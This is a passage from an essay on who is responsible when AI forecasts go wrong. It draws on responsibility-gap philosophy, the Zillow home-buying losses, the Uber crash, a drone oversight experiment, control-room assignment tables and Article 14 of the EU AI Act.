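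Matthias's argument still holds for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect. These exist, but an organisation that has used a forecasting model for years will already have seen most of the model's ordinary errors.

Even when nobody deserves blame, other forms of responsibility may remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, nobody can explain their part in the decision to the people it affected. In a public accountability gap, officials cannot answer to citizens. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use a system don't recognise or fulfil their duty to prevent harm. The warehouse owner might accept that nobody deserves blame for the low forecast and still expect an explanation.

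### Does the deployer stay responsible?

Some philosophers deny that automation creates responsibility gaps. One of their arguments, which Mainz and colleagues call the "tracing back strategy", uses the example of a drunk driver. The driver may have had no real control over the car when it crashed, but we still hold the driver responsible for choosing to drink. In the same way, an organisation that can't control each forecast still controlled the decision to use the model.

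Bleher and Braun report that Daniel Tigard uses pets to make a related argument. Owners are commonly responsible for damage their animals cause, even when they could neither control nor foresee it. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because in the supposed cases either someone is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless.

Tracing responsibility for a harm back to the deployer works well when the deployer took a risk it should have avoided. If a grid operator put an untested model into service to save money, its managers are responsible for the shortage that followed. The comparison with drunk driving is much weaker when the deployer tested the model, kept a fallback and trained its staff. Tracing the harm back then leads to someone who made a reasonable choice, whereas driving drunk is wrong whether or not a crash follows.

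The comparison with pet owners is more useful for deciding who should pay compensation than who is to blame, because a dog's owner may have to pay for a coat the dog tore even if the owner did nothing wrong.

Mainz and colleagues accept that a government that introduces an automated system is at least partly responsible for what the system does. They doubt that it is always fully responsible, because it would then be puzzling that so many people believe in responsibility gaps. This reason is weak, since many people can share a mistake, but their main argument doesn't depend on it.

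Other philosophers argue that AI creates too much responsibility instead of too little, because many people can be responsible for the same harm. Compensation has to add up to the size of the loss, but blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide between them. An operator who ignored a clear warning can't claim only one-sixth of the blame because five colleagues ignored it too.

Bleher and Braun take a middle position. They treat responsibility gaps as a real risk but attribute them to badly managed diffusion of responsibility. Their example is a German hospital, where the head physician is legally responsible for a department, the management is responsible for staff and equipment, and a patient may also sue the attending doctor for malpractice. Several people can therefore be responsible for one poor outcome, but the hospital functions because their duties are reasonably clear.

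This view fits forecasting best because most people in a forecasting chain have some control over part of it, and the usual problem is that nobody has settled who must do what. It also allows for the rare failure that nobody could have foreseen, without implying that nobody can ever be responsible for a learning model.

### Could a gap be a good thing?

Mainz and colleagues ask whether a responsibility gap would always be bad. They imagine a government deciding who qualifies for financial aid. It can use human officials or an AI system, and the two are about equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistakes. Either way, some people will be denied money they are due.

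When an official makes a mistake, it harms the applicant and makes the official responsible for a wrong, for which they may face blame, guilt or dismissal. If the AI decides and there is a true responsibility gap, the applicant suffers the same loss but no official is responsible for it. Mainz and colleagues conclude that this gives the government one reason to prefer the AI.

They add that being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person even if it has no consequences. Suppose your daughter Anna and another girl, Dora, are hurt in a fight that one of them started and the other fought in self-defence. The video of the fight is ruined, neither girl remembers it, and nobody will ever find out who started it. You would still hope that Anna didn't. The philosopher John Danaher earlier defended some responsibility gaps because they spare people the psychological burden of tragic choices, but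 this example involves no tragic choice, and Anna has no memory that could trouble her.

Mainz and colleagues claim only that this counts in favour of a gap, and they accept that other reasons may outweigh it in most real cases. In forecasting, the case for a gap is strongest for choices such as which district loses power in a shortage, which an operator might reasonably be glad to leave to a rule.

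For most forecasts, though, the benefit of sparing the operator seems small, because an honest forecasting error is rarely a wrong that burdens someone's life. The assumption of equal accuracy also overlooks how responsibility can improve decisions. An official who would feel bad about rejecting a valid claim may read a doubtful application twice, and a person who must explain a decision can learn from it. An organisation can also protect its staff from unfair blame without removing responsibility altogether.

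### Where responsibility leaks out

Responsibility in a forecasting chain usually disappears through ordinary working arrangements, such as treating silence as approval. If nobody objects within a few minutes, the forecast takes effect and the system logs it as approved by the operator. The entry looks the same whether the operator studied the forecast, glanced at it or was away from the desk. Staff who later use the forecast assume that somebody checked it, while the operator may think that the job was only to watch for alarms.

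Some responsibility is also lost when **each party meets only its own specification**. Suppose a weather supplier is allowed to be wrong by up to 2°C, and each degree changes demand by 300 megawatts. The demand model is allowed to be wrong by up to 2 percent of 30,000 megawatts. The meter feed is allowed to run 15 minutes late, at a time of evening when demand rises by 1,600 megawatts an hour.

| Part of the chain | Permitted error | Effect on the forecast |
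|---|---|---|
| Weather supplier | 2°C | 600 MW |
| Demand model | 2 percent | 600 MW |
| Meter feed | 15 minutes late | 400 MW |
| All in the same direction | | 1,600 MW |

On most evenings these errors are smaller or partly cancel. But if the grid keeps 1,200 megawatts in reserve and all three errors reach their permitted limits in the same direction, the grid is 400 megawatts short. Each supplier can show that it met its contract, but no contract required anyone to add up the permitted errors and compare the total with the reserve.

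Committees make it harder to identify the person behind a decision. A committee that meets for two hours a month and approves 40 models a year can spend 36 minutes on each. Members with doubts may assume that a colleague with more expertise is satisfied. Meeting minutes record the approval, but often not who argued for it or why. The published accounts of Michigan's pause in sepsis alerts likewise don't identify who ordered it.

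An **inherited default** can stay in use even though nobody now involved decided on it. Suppose a hospital installs a risk model with an alert threshold that the provider suggested. The provider regards the threshold as the hospital's choice because the hospital could have changed it, while the hospital's doctors regard it as the provider's choice because it came with the software. Five years later, the people who installed the model have left, and their successors have never considered the threshold. People who leave a setting unchanged are also making a decision, though they rarely feel that they are.

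Responsibility can also be lost when an outside provider changes the model. The deployer's staff tested a version that no longer runs, and the provider's engineers may not know which decisions depend on the new one. In the Australian incident of August 2025, a provider's update clearly caused the false zeros and the surplus that followed, but it is much less clear who should have checked for a sudden fall to zero before the forecasts reached the market.

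Spreading responsibility is most dangerous when the checks depend on each other. An operator may trust a forecast because a committee approved the model, while the committee may have approved the model because it expected an operator to review every forecast. Each has a reasonable excuse for checking lightly, so the forecast goes out without a proper check even though both gave their approval.

### How much responsibility do operators feel?

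Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, but the feeling affects how carefully people work. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how a support system that limits an operator's options changes that feeling. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 in the final sample.

Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In each video a problem arose, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the human had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

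In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how responsible they felt and how responsible they considered the AI and its developer.

People with a single option felt less responsible than people in each other group. They also felt that they knew less about the situation and had done less to cause the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six options. Removing most of the bad choices therefore didn't noticeably reduce it, as long as some choice remained.

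Participants given one option made better and faster decisions than everyone else, but two options produced no significant improvement over six. The support system improved performance only when it left no options to choose between, which was also when people felt less responsible. Participants in the one-option group could formally reject the AI's choice, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues ask whether organisations should require human oversight at all in such a case. An operator who can only accept a forecast is in much the same position as that group.

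Nobody could have prevented the crash on the final flight, whichever group they were in, yet the people with several options felt more responsible. An organisation might therefore make operators feel responsible by giving them a few useless alternatives and no real control. That would probably create moral crumple zones, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

Another possible explanation for the difference is that some participants with more options felt more responsible because they had made real mistakes. In the earlier flights, they could crash the drone by choosing badly, while participants with one option could crash it only by rejecting that option or running out of time. Everyone answered the questionnaire after all ten flights, so earlier crashes could have affected their answers.

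People in the one-option group felt less responsible, but that responsibility did not clearly pass to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, neither did ratings of the AI's, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. In every group, people rated the AI and its developer as equally responsible. This troubles the researchers because most philosophers think only people can be morally responsible. An operator who sees the AI as a moral agent may wrongly assume that it has weighed the ethics of a decision.

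The participants were not trained operators and the drones were simulated, so the size of the effect may differ in a control room. Faas and colleagues didn't ask about the organisation that deployed the drone. This matters for forecasting because the deployer usually decides how much choice an operator gets. It would be useful to ask operators whether they think their employer is responsible when the only option on their screen is to accept.

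### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in April 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It made cash offers to owners, renovated the homes and tried to resell them for a small profit. Each offer therefore relied on a forecast of what the home would be worth three to six months later.

In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, citing a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business. *Case Update* (2024), by Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents shareholders, records a $304 million write-down on homes bought in the third quarter and a 25 percent cut in staff. The chief executive told investors that Zillow had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough to make the business safe.

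Shareholders who sued Zillow gave a different explanation in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). They alleged that the algorithm's offers in early 2021 were too low to attract enough sellers, so managers raised them. These allegations rest largely on press reports and unnamed former employees, and were never tested at trial.

According to the complaint, automatic add-ons could raise an offer by as much as 7 percent under an initiative called Project Ketchup. Purchases rose from 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021 to 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. One former analyst described pricing a home at $800,000 and seeing the system add $75,000. The analyst could change other values in the pricing spreadsheet but not the add-on. The analyst said add-ons applied to about 10 percent of offers at first and 90 percent by September.

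In Zillow Group's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for a Supreme Court hearing, the company's lawyers also wrote that home prices had risen unusually fast and that Zillow adjusted its offers so that they would not be too low. When price growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2021, those adjustments led Zillow to pay more for homes than it could later sell them for.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what the adjustments were for and whether Zillow misled investors about them. If an adjustment estimated how much a home's price would rise, it was part of the forecast, and its failure was a forecasting error. If managers used it to persuade more owners to sell, it was a decision to pay more than the forecast justified.

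Suppose the $800,000 home had later sold for $820,000. The analyst's price was then $20,000 too low, and the final offer of $875,000 was $55,000 too high. Anyone who saw only the offer and the sale price would blame the forecast for the whole $55,000. If the analyst's price and the add-on were recorded separately, along with the reason for the add-on, an investigator could see that the add-on caused the error and ask the right person about it.

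Zillow's $304 million write-down was about $31,000 for each home it bought in the third quarter, close to the $28,000 that a 7 percent add-on would put on a $400,000 home. The figures would be similar whether managers had tried to predict rising prices or to buy more homes, so they don't settle the dispute. Renovation delays may also have added to the losses.

A district court ruled in August 2024 that people who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 could sue the company as a group, and the Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld that ruling. Neither court decided whether Zillow had committed fraud or who was responsible for its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal in October 2026, about a year before the planned trial.

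Later that month Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash without admitting wrongdoing, according to Stempel (2026) in *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*. Insurance would cover about $48 million. The settlement, which still needed a judge's approval when Zillow announced it, would compensate shareholders for allegedly misleading statements, but it does not identify anyone who set a bad price.

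The former employees' accounts in the complaint suggest the following division of control, which bears on who could have answered for each price. Zillow has not confirmed this division.

| Part of the price | Who controlled it, by these accounts | What they could have explained |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the home | An analyst, with help from an algorithm | The home's details and the basis for the estimate |
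| Add-on | The pricing team or the machine-learning team | Why it was this large, and whether it was a prediction |
| Purchase target and appetite for risk | Senior managers | Why buying more homes justified paying more |

The middle row shows the clearest sign of diffused responsibility. One former employee believed that the pricing team was responsible for the add-ons, but on questioning the increases was told that their supervisor was not making the decisions. The analyst thought the add-ons reflected the machine-learning team's view of future prices. When staff complained to that team, it reportedly insisted that the system was working correctly.

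Matthias's argument doesn't fit this case well, because both sides said people had adjusted the prices. Those people could not know when the housing market would slow, but they could foresee that higher offers would lose more money if it did. The managers who chose the purchase target and whoever set the add-ons were best placed to answer for the result. The analyst could not change the add-ons but said they counted against the analyst's own record for accurate pricing.

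## How can a named person be made answerable, and fairly?

Zillow's analyst put a price on each home but had no power over the add-on applied afterwards. An organisation trying to end diffused responsibility can easily repeat this arrangement, because it can assign a task to a named person without paying for the means to do it.

### What a fair assignment requires

Having to explain an outcome is different from deserving blame for it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, hold that a person must answer for an outcome if they helped cause it, acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or a standard that others could reasonably expect of them. It is therefore often fair to ask an operator why a low forecast went out, even when punishing them would be unfair.

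Porter and colleagues also set conditions for giving someone a role. The task should be clear, suit the situation, be feasible and not conflict with the person's other duties. For a control-room operator, these conditions amount to five requirements.

| Condition | What the operator needs | Who has to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A way to tell that this forecast may be wrong, such as current meter readings | The model owner and the provider |
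| A working control | An override that reaches the software making the decisions | The engineers |
| Authority | A written right to use the control | The manager |
| Time | Enough minutes to check the forecast before it takes effect | The manager, and whoever sets the timetable |
| Protection | No penalty for a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong | The manager |

Everything in the right-hand column is the work of someone other than the named person. In October 2025, Texas operators saw a forecast spike, knew it was wrong and chose a better forecast in time. A software bug blocked the switch, so nobody could fairly blame them for the prices that followed.

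An operator can also be fairly answerable for one error and not for another, because an absurd forecast takes much less time to spot than a plausible wrong one. An assignment of responsibility should therefore specify the error. Responsibility for "the forecast" is too broad to be fair. An assignment could instead require the operator to compare each hourly forecast with the latest meter readings and report any gap above 1,000 megawatts, which a person can do and a reviewer can check.

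Managers can easily give operators conflicting duties by accident. For example, a manager might tell operators to correct every bad forecast but also set a target of no more than five overrides a shift. On a shift with eight bad forecasts, an operator cannot do both.

### Naming someone who lacks the means

A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but had no category for a person crossing outside a crosswalk and spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react.

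The driver alone received a criminal sentence. Uber settled with the family, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, because she was looking down instead of at the road, but use the case to illustrate a "liability sink", a person who absorbs the legal liability that several parties should share. It was fair to ask the driver why she was looking away. But she could not have explained why the software didn't recognise a pedestrian or why its warning came so late, and the verdict on her left nobody responsible for answering those questions.

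Even careful policy documents can encourage the mistake of treating a person's role as sufficient for blame. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics states that responsibility and liability for AI-based decisions should always be attributable to people according to their role. Porter and colleagues object to "always". They argue that a role is necessary for blame but not sufficient, because a system can cause harm even when everyone does their job properly.

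A person can be in full formal control and still lack the knowledge to answer for a result. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses an imaginary hiring manager, Herbert, whose software recommends rejecting an applicant but gives no reasons. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert has good reason to think it fair. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert cannot be blamed for the discrimination or adequately explain it, and has become a messenger for the software's verdict.

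That seems right about the discrimination, but Herbert can still explain why he relied on the software, and whoever accredited it can explain what they tested. Similarly, a grid operator who follows an opaque demand forecast can describe the checks made that night, but only the model owner can explain why anyone considered the model fit for use.

Making a named operator responsible for errors doesn't make them easier to find. Suppose a shift contains eight wrong forecasts, and the screen shows enough evidence to detect three. If the company holds the operator responsible for all eight, the other five will still go out. The model owner may also have less reason to look for them, because the operator already takes the blame.

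### Two tests for meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a person might be present without really controlling anything. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. They adapted both from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The system that must meet these conditions includes the people and procedures around the machine.

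**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. It has to detect the relevant facts and change its behaviour when those facts, or the reasons of the people it serves, change. A system can have an accurate record and still fail this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without error, but engineers found that it was relying on the background. Most of the wolf pictures contained snow, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

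A demand model can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it has learned to forecast low demand on Sundays, but demand is low then because factories are shut. It will do well for months, then forecast far too much demand on a public holiday that falls on a Tuesday. Engineers can look for such errors before they cause harm by rerunning the model on a past day's data with one fact changed. If they mark the factories as closed and the forecast hardly changes, the model is relying on the day of the week rather than on whether the factories are open.

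Tracking also requires the system to respond to reasons. Suppose a storm has disabled a hospital's backup generator, so a power shortage tonight would be much worse than usual. The demand forecast should stay the same, because demand hasn't changed, but the grid should hold more reserve. If an operator can order another 300 megawatts, the system as a whole responds to the hospital's need even though the model has no data about it. The system fails the tracking test if nobody can order more reserve, however accurate its forecasts are.

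**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which tracing fails because no one meets both requirements. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

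This failure could happen in forecasting if a model owner knows that the new version misses steep evening rises in demand but assumes that operators will correct them. The operators accept that correcting errors is their job, but believe the model handles steep rises well. A short written warning and ten minutes at shift handover would be enough to tell them about the problem.

A person can also be responsible for an outcome because of what they did or failed to do earlier. Van den Hoven gives the example of a pilot "locked in" by a cockpit system that leaves no way to avoid a collision. If the pilot could have checked the system before the flight and didn't, the pilot may be responsible for the crash. If the pilot did check, responsibility may lie with one of the engineers, inspectors or mechanics the pilot has to rely on. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible. A control-room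 operator could reasonably ask at the start of a shift which model version is running, whether the override works and who is on call. The system should make the answers easy to find.

Requiring people to understand a system doesn't ensure that they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of six matters a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, from its accuracy to the enemy's ability to tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders could assess all six just because the rules required it. Likewise, an operator's signature on a training form is weak evidence that the operator knows when the model fails.

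Tracing is too easy to pass in one respect, because a single engineer at the provider who understands the model and accepts responsibility for it would be enough, even if that engineer is asleep in another country when the forecast goes wrong. For forecasts that take effect within minutes, an organisation should also require that somebody who passes the test can act before the forecast takes effect. Neither test guarantees good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is still in control of it.

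Kozlovski raises a different problem, which is that reasons do not always favour one option. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not equally good either. A grid operator who has to cut power to one of two districts may face a similar choice if one has more elderly residents and the other has a food depot. Kozlovski examines three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should follow and finds that none deals adequately with such cases. Deciding in advance who makes these choices would help a control room. That person can then explain why the chosen option was acceptable, but should not be expected to prove that it was the only right one.

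### How much can the person change?

Chiodo and colleagues sort human-in-the-loop arrangements by how a person's answers affect the calculation. They use a concept from computability theory called an oracle machine, a program that can pause and send a question to an outside source, in this case a human. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results.

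| Arrangement | Real questions | What an operator of a demand forecast could do |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Let the forecast through or stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | Choose among three forecasts, or enter a figure |
| Involved interaction | Several, with more calculation between them | Say whether a steelworks will run and whether the weather feed is sound, then respond to the new forecast |

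This classification can expose sham involvement. An operator might answer six questions on a screen, but if none of the answers affects the forecast, the role is still trivial monitoring. Engineers can test this by changing the answers while keeping the data the same and seeing whether the forecast changes. "Trivial" describes only the operator's effect on the calculation. The role can still be valuable, because stopping a bad forecast can prevent a great deal of harm.

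The researchers also sort failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Only one group, the person, is about the operator. The researchers based the groups on observations from ethics consultations with startups between 2020 and 2022, which they then compared with published work. An investigator can therefore use the groups to look for a cause, but not to judge how common each cause is.

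Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction between person and machine, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But they find that more frequent exchanges make it easier to explain what went into the result and harder to determine whose contribution caused a failure, a trade-off they call unavoidable. When the person makes only a single decision at the end, their part is clear but the machine's calculation stays hidden.

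Suppose an operator answers two questions about tomorrow, and the model uses the answers in its forecast. The answer "mild weather" alone would lower the forecast by 300 megawatts, and the answer "local holiday" alone would lower it by 500. Together they lower it by 1,400, because the model has learned that many people go out on mild holidays. Both answers prove wrong, and the forecast is 1,400 megawatts too low. Correcting only the weather answer would have reduced the error by 900 megawatts, and correcting only the holiday answer would have reduced it by 1,100. Those reductions add up to 2,000 megawatts, more than the whole error, so there is no single correct way to divide the error between the two answers.

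The trade-off matters less for blame than the researchers suggest. If the system stores every answer, engineers can rerun the forecast and see how each answer changed it. A reviewer then only has to ask whether the operator had good grounds for each answer, without dividing 1,400 megawatts between them. Compensation is harder because somebody has to pay a definite sum. Chiodo and colleagues point to British asbestos cases in which courts could not tell which employer had caused a worker's cancer, so they set each employer's liability according to its share of the worker's exposure.

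### Reasons to contest a forecast, and the right to act on them

People who use a system's output often have no independent way to check it. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose giving them "defeaters", a term from the theory of knowledge for information that undermines a belief. An undercutting defeater shows that the system is unreliable in this case, and a rebutting defeater is independent evidence that its output is wrong.

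Undercutting and rebutting defeaters call for different responses in a control room. If the weather feed stopped at ten o'clock, the operator has an undercutting defeater. The forecast is suspect, but nothing indicates the right number, so a fallback is the natural choice. If the forecast for the next hour is 18,000 megawatts and the meters show demand steady at 20,000, the operator has a rebutting defeater. The meter readings also suggest a better figure, so an override makes sense. A screen that shows only a general confidence score gives the operator neither kind of defeater.

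Operators also need the power to act on such evidence. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poorly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency" to prevent harm. They define human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. On this definition, a person who happens to see the output is not overseeing the system. The organisation has to appoint people to the role, train them and divide the tasks explicitly.

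Gaube and colleagues separate at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and changes the model or the way people work with it, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. In a control room, these would fall mainly to the operator, the model owner and a compliance officer. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and the paper offers a template for recording who does what, but no evidence that organisations using it have fewer failures. It is useful here mainly because it stops the operator from becoming the only overseer, since an operator can't fairly answer for a slow drift that appears only in six weeks of records.

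### An assignment table for the control room

The table below applies these ideas to the grid in the earlier examples. It uses the suggested override limits, which let an operator change the forecast by up to 500 megawatts for four hours and require a supervisor's agreement for more.

| Action | Who may order it | Who stands in | Who must know at once | Who answers if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
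| Override up to 500 MW | Operator | Second operator | Nobody, if the operator logs it | Operator, if a warning was visible in time |
| Larger override | Supervisor | Operator, in a declared emergency | Everyone scheduling power plants | Operator for not asking, supervisor for not replying |
| Rollback | Model owner | Duty engineer, if a preset trigger applies and the owner hasn't replied within 10 minutes | Operator and all users of the forecast | Model owner, then the engineer once authority passes |
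| Shutdown | Operator in an emergency, otherwise the model owner | Supervisor | Model owner, duty engineer and all users | Operator in an emergency, model owner for a lasting fault |
| Restart | Model owner and operator together | Nobody | All users of the forecast | Model owner, if the fallback runs longer than necessary |

Nobody stands in for the person responsible for restarting, because waiting is usually safe as long as the fallback works. The manager answers for any post in the table that was empty, and for anyone listed there who lacked one of the five conditions.

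The last column is the one that organisations most often leave out. Leaving it out preserves the unequal blame that discourages overrides.

### A bad forecast at 2 a.m.

Suppose engineers put version 4.3 of the demand model into service at 22:00. At 02:00 it forecasts 18,000 megawatts for 03:00. Metered demand is 20,100 megawatts and has been falling by about 300 an hour, so the operator expects about 19,800 at 03:00. Version 4.2, still running in the background, forecasts 19,700. The two versions have differed by more than 1,500 megawatts in three consecutive runs, a preset trigger for calling the duty engineer.

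At 02:03 the operator adds 500 megawatts, the most one person may add without approval. At 02:05 the supervisor agrees to raise the addition to 1,800, which brings the forecast to 19,800. The operator then calls the duty engineer, who reaches the model owner at 02:07. The owner looks at both versions and orders a rollback at 02:15, and version 4.2 is in service by 02:30. The operator removes the 1,800 megawatts as version 4.2 takes over, because leaving them in place would push the forecast to 21,500. The engineer confirms that the market software is receiving the new figure.

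If the operator had let 18,000 stand, it would be fair to ask why, and probably fair to assign some blame, since the evidence was on the screen and there was time to use it. If the meter feed had failed and the screen hadn't shown version 4.2, the operator would have seen only a number that was plausible for a mild night. The model owner would then be the person to question, for putting a new version into service without giving the night shift anything to compare it with.

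The operator's override could also have been reasonable and wrong. Suppose version 4.3 receives notices of planned disconnections, and its new forecast is correct because data centres using 1,800 megawatts are due to disconnect at 02:45. The operator's two checks would not show this, because neither the recent meter readings nor the older model includes the notices. If the extra power costs $40 per megawatt-hour, an hour of the override wastes $72,000. The operator should explain the decision but not be penalised for it, and the reviewer should ask who left the notices off the operator's screen.

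Suppose the model owner is unreachable on the same night. The engineer calls at 02:07 and 02:12 and gets no answer. At 02:17 the authority passes to the engineer, who orders the rollback at once, only two minutes later than the owner did in the first case. If the rollback fails, the operator can still shut the component down and use demand from the same hour yesterday instead.

Without a named stand-in, the engineer would probably wait. The operator's addition would expire at 06:00, just as demand starts to climb, and by then the faulty model's error might be 3,000 megawatts instead of 1,800. The operator would in effect be forecasting by hand all night on top of their normal work, and might take the blame for any mistake in the morning.

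Who answers for the delay depends on why the owner was unreachable. An owner who was on call and had switched off the phone answers for being unreachable, though not for what the engineer then decided. If the owner was off duty and the rota named nobody else, the manager answers. An engineer who had written authority to act but waited until morning would have to explain why.

Naming a stand-in takes little effort and makes it less likely that a call goes unanswered. If the owner and a stand-in engineer each miss one night call in ten, the chance that both miss the same call is 1 percent, provided their reasons are unrelated. The chance would be much higher if both relied on the same phone network and the power cut that caused the fault also disrupted that network.

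### The grid body's answer and the weather body's

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for power grids in the United States, much of Canada and part of Mexico, holds that operators have the final say on AI-generated actions. This suits a control room because it settles at once whether to follow the operator or the software when they differ.

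But giving operators the final say meets only one of the five conditions, authority. In California's five-minute market, an operator may question any of the day's 288 runs but has time to study very few. The position also concerns actions, so it doesn't settle who answers for an update that makes the forecasts worse. A grid company that adopted it and did nothing else would make the operator answerable without providing the means to do the job.

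The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, says in *Artificial intelligence* that human experts "remain responsible" for checking AI output, judging its uncertainty, accounting for the people and places most at risk locally, and turning the result into practical advice. It also insists that national weather services stay the authoritative source of public warnings. In October 2025, WMO's member countries approved technical regulations intended to have national law support that role, according to WMO's *World Meteorological Congress endorses actions to promote AI for forecasts and warnings*.

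WMO therefore gives responsibility to a profession and an institution, whereas NERC gives the final decision to the person on shift. A town that receives a bad flood warning knows which body has to explain it, even if the forecast came from a technology company's model. But "human experts" doesn't identify a person, so each weather service still has to decide which forecaster approves a warning and who may withdraw it. The expert can also be responsible for a forecast without changing the model's figure. After two seasons in which an AI model's hurricane tracks were more accurate than the official ones, a forecaster might evaluate that model's track carefully and issue it unchanged.

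WMO's position places a heavier burden on some forecasters than on others. WMO acknowledges that AI models may perform less well where observations are sparse, and that access to data, computing and specialist skills remains unequal. The forecasters who most need to catch a model's errors may therefore have the least to check it against. A pilot project in Malawi addresses this by letting local forecasters run AI forecasts themselves, compare them with existing forecasts and measure their accuracy. This gives them some of the knowledge they need to be fairly held responsible.

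### Does responsibility belong higher up?

A critic could object that this focus on operators overlooks managers, who matter most. Managers choose the tool, the number of staff and the time allowed for checks, so most of the five conditions depend on them, and the operator on duty at 2 a.m. has to work with their decisions. Porter and colleagues argue that in the Uber case, attention to the person nearest the accident helped to obscure possible failures upstream, such as inadequate safeguards in the vehicle and a poor safety culture.

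The objection is strong, and part of it can be quantified. Suppose a manager saves $300,000 a year by removing the second operator from night shifts. Four serious forecast errors occur at night each year, and each costs $400,000 if nobody catches it. The chance of missing an error is 20 percent with two operators and 50 percent with one. The cut therefore adds 4 × 0.3 × $400,000, or $480,000, to the expected yearly loss, which is $180,000 more than it saves. The manager's decision is bad regardless of who is on duty when an error gets through, and a reviewer could identify it as bad before any accident.

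Operators should be answerable as well as managers. A manager asleep at home can't see that the forecast is 1,800 megawatts below the meter readings, and an operator who isn't responsible for noticing has less reason to look. Thompson's warning against habitually blaming whoever is at the top also applies. The five conditions are as relevant to managers as to operators. A manager who asked for a second operator and didn't get the budget has a good excuse, and the question of responsibility then passes to whoever refused the money.

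It is fairest to hold each person answerable for the decisions they could have made differently. The operator answers for the forecast issued on their shift, the model owner for the version in service, and the manager for the rota and the choice of tool. Organisations already log each operator override with a time, a reason and a name. They could record staffing cuts and software purchases in the same way, along with the risk the manager expected and accepted. An investigator would then have as much evidence for questioning the manager's judgement as the operator's.

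## What do laws and official rules require?

The European Union's AI Act requires two of the three controls, override and shutdown, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that make forecasts about individual people, but generally not those that forecast shop sales or electricity demand, even when a great deal depends on the forecasts.

### Article 14, control by control

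Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026.

The people assigned to oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits well enough to notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, reject the output, and stop the system. The last two are controls. Article 14 does not define the words it uses for them, but a hospital might apply those words to a patient's risk score as follows.

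| Power in Article 14 | Possible meaning in a hospital | Closest control |
|---|---|---|
| Decide not to use the system | A nurse assesses an unusual patient without the score | Override |
| Disregard an output | The nurse sees a low score and orders tests anyway | Override |
| Override an output | The nurse replaces "low risk" with "high risk" | Override |
| Reverse an output | A doctor cancels a discharge that followed from a low score | Correction of a decision already made |
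| Halt the system in a safe state | The ward stops the alerts and returns to regular checks | Shutdown |

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, mentions rollback to an earlier version. The power to reverse an output is not a substitute, because it undoes one result and leaves the faulty model running. A provider may choose rollback as the best way to repair a fault, but a deployer needs a contractual right to demand it.

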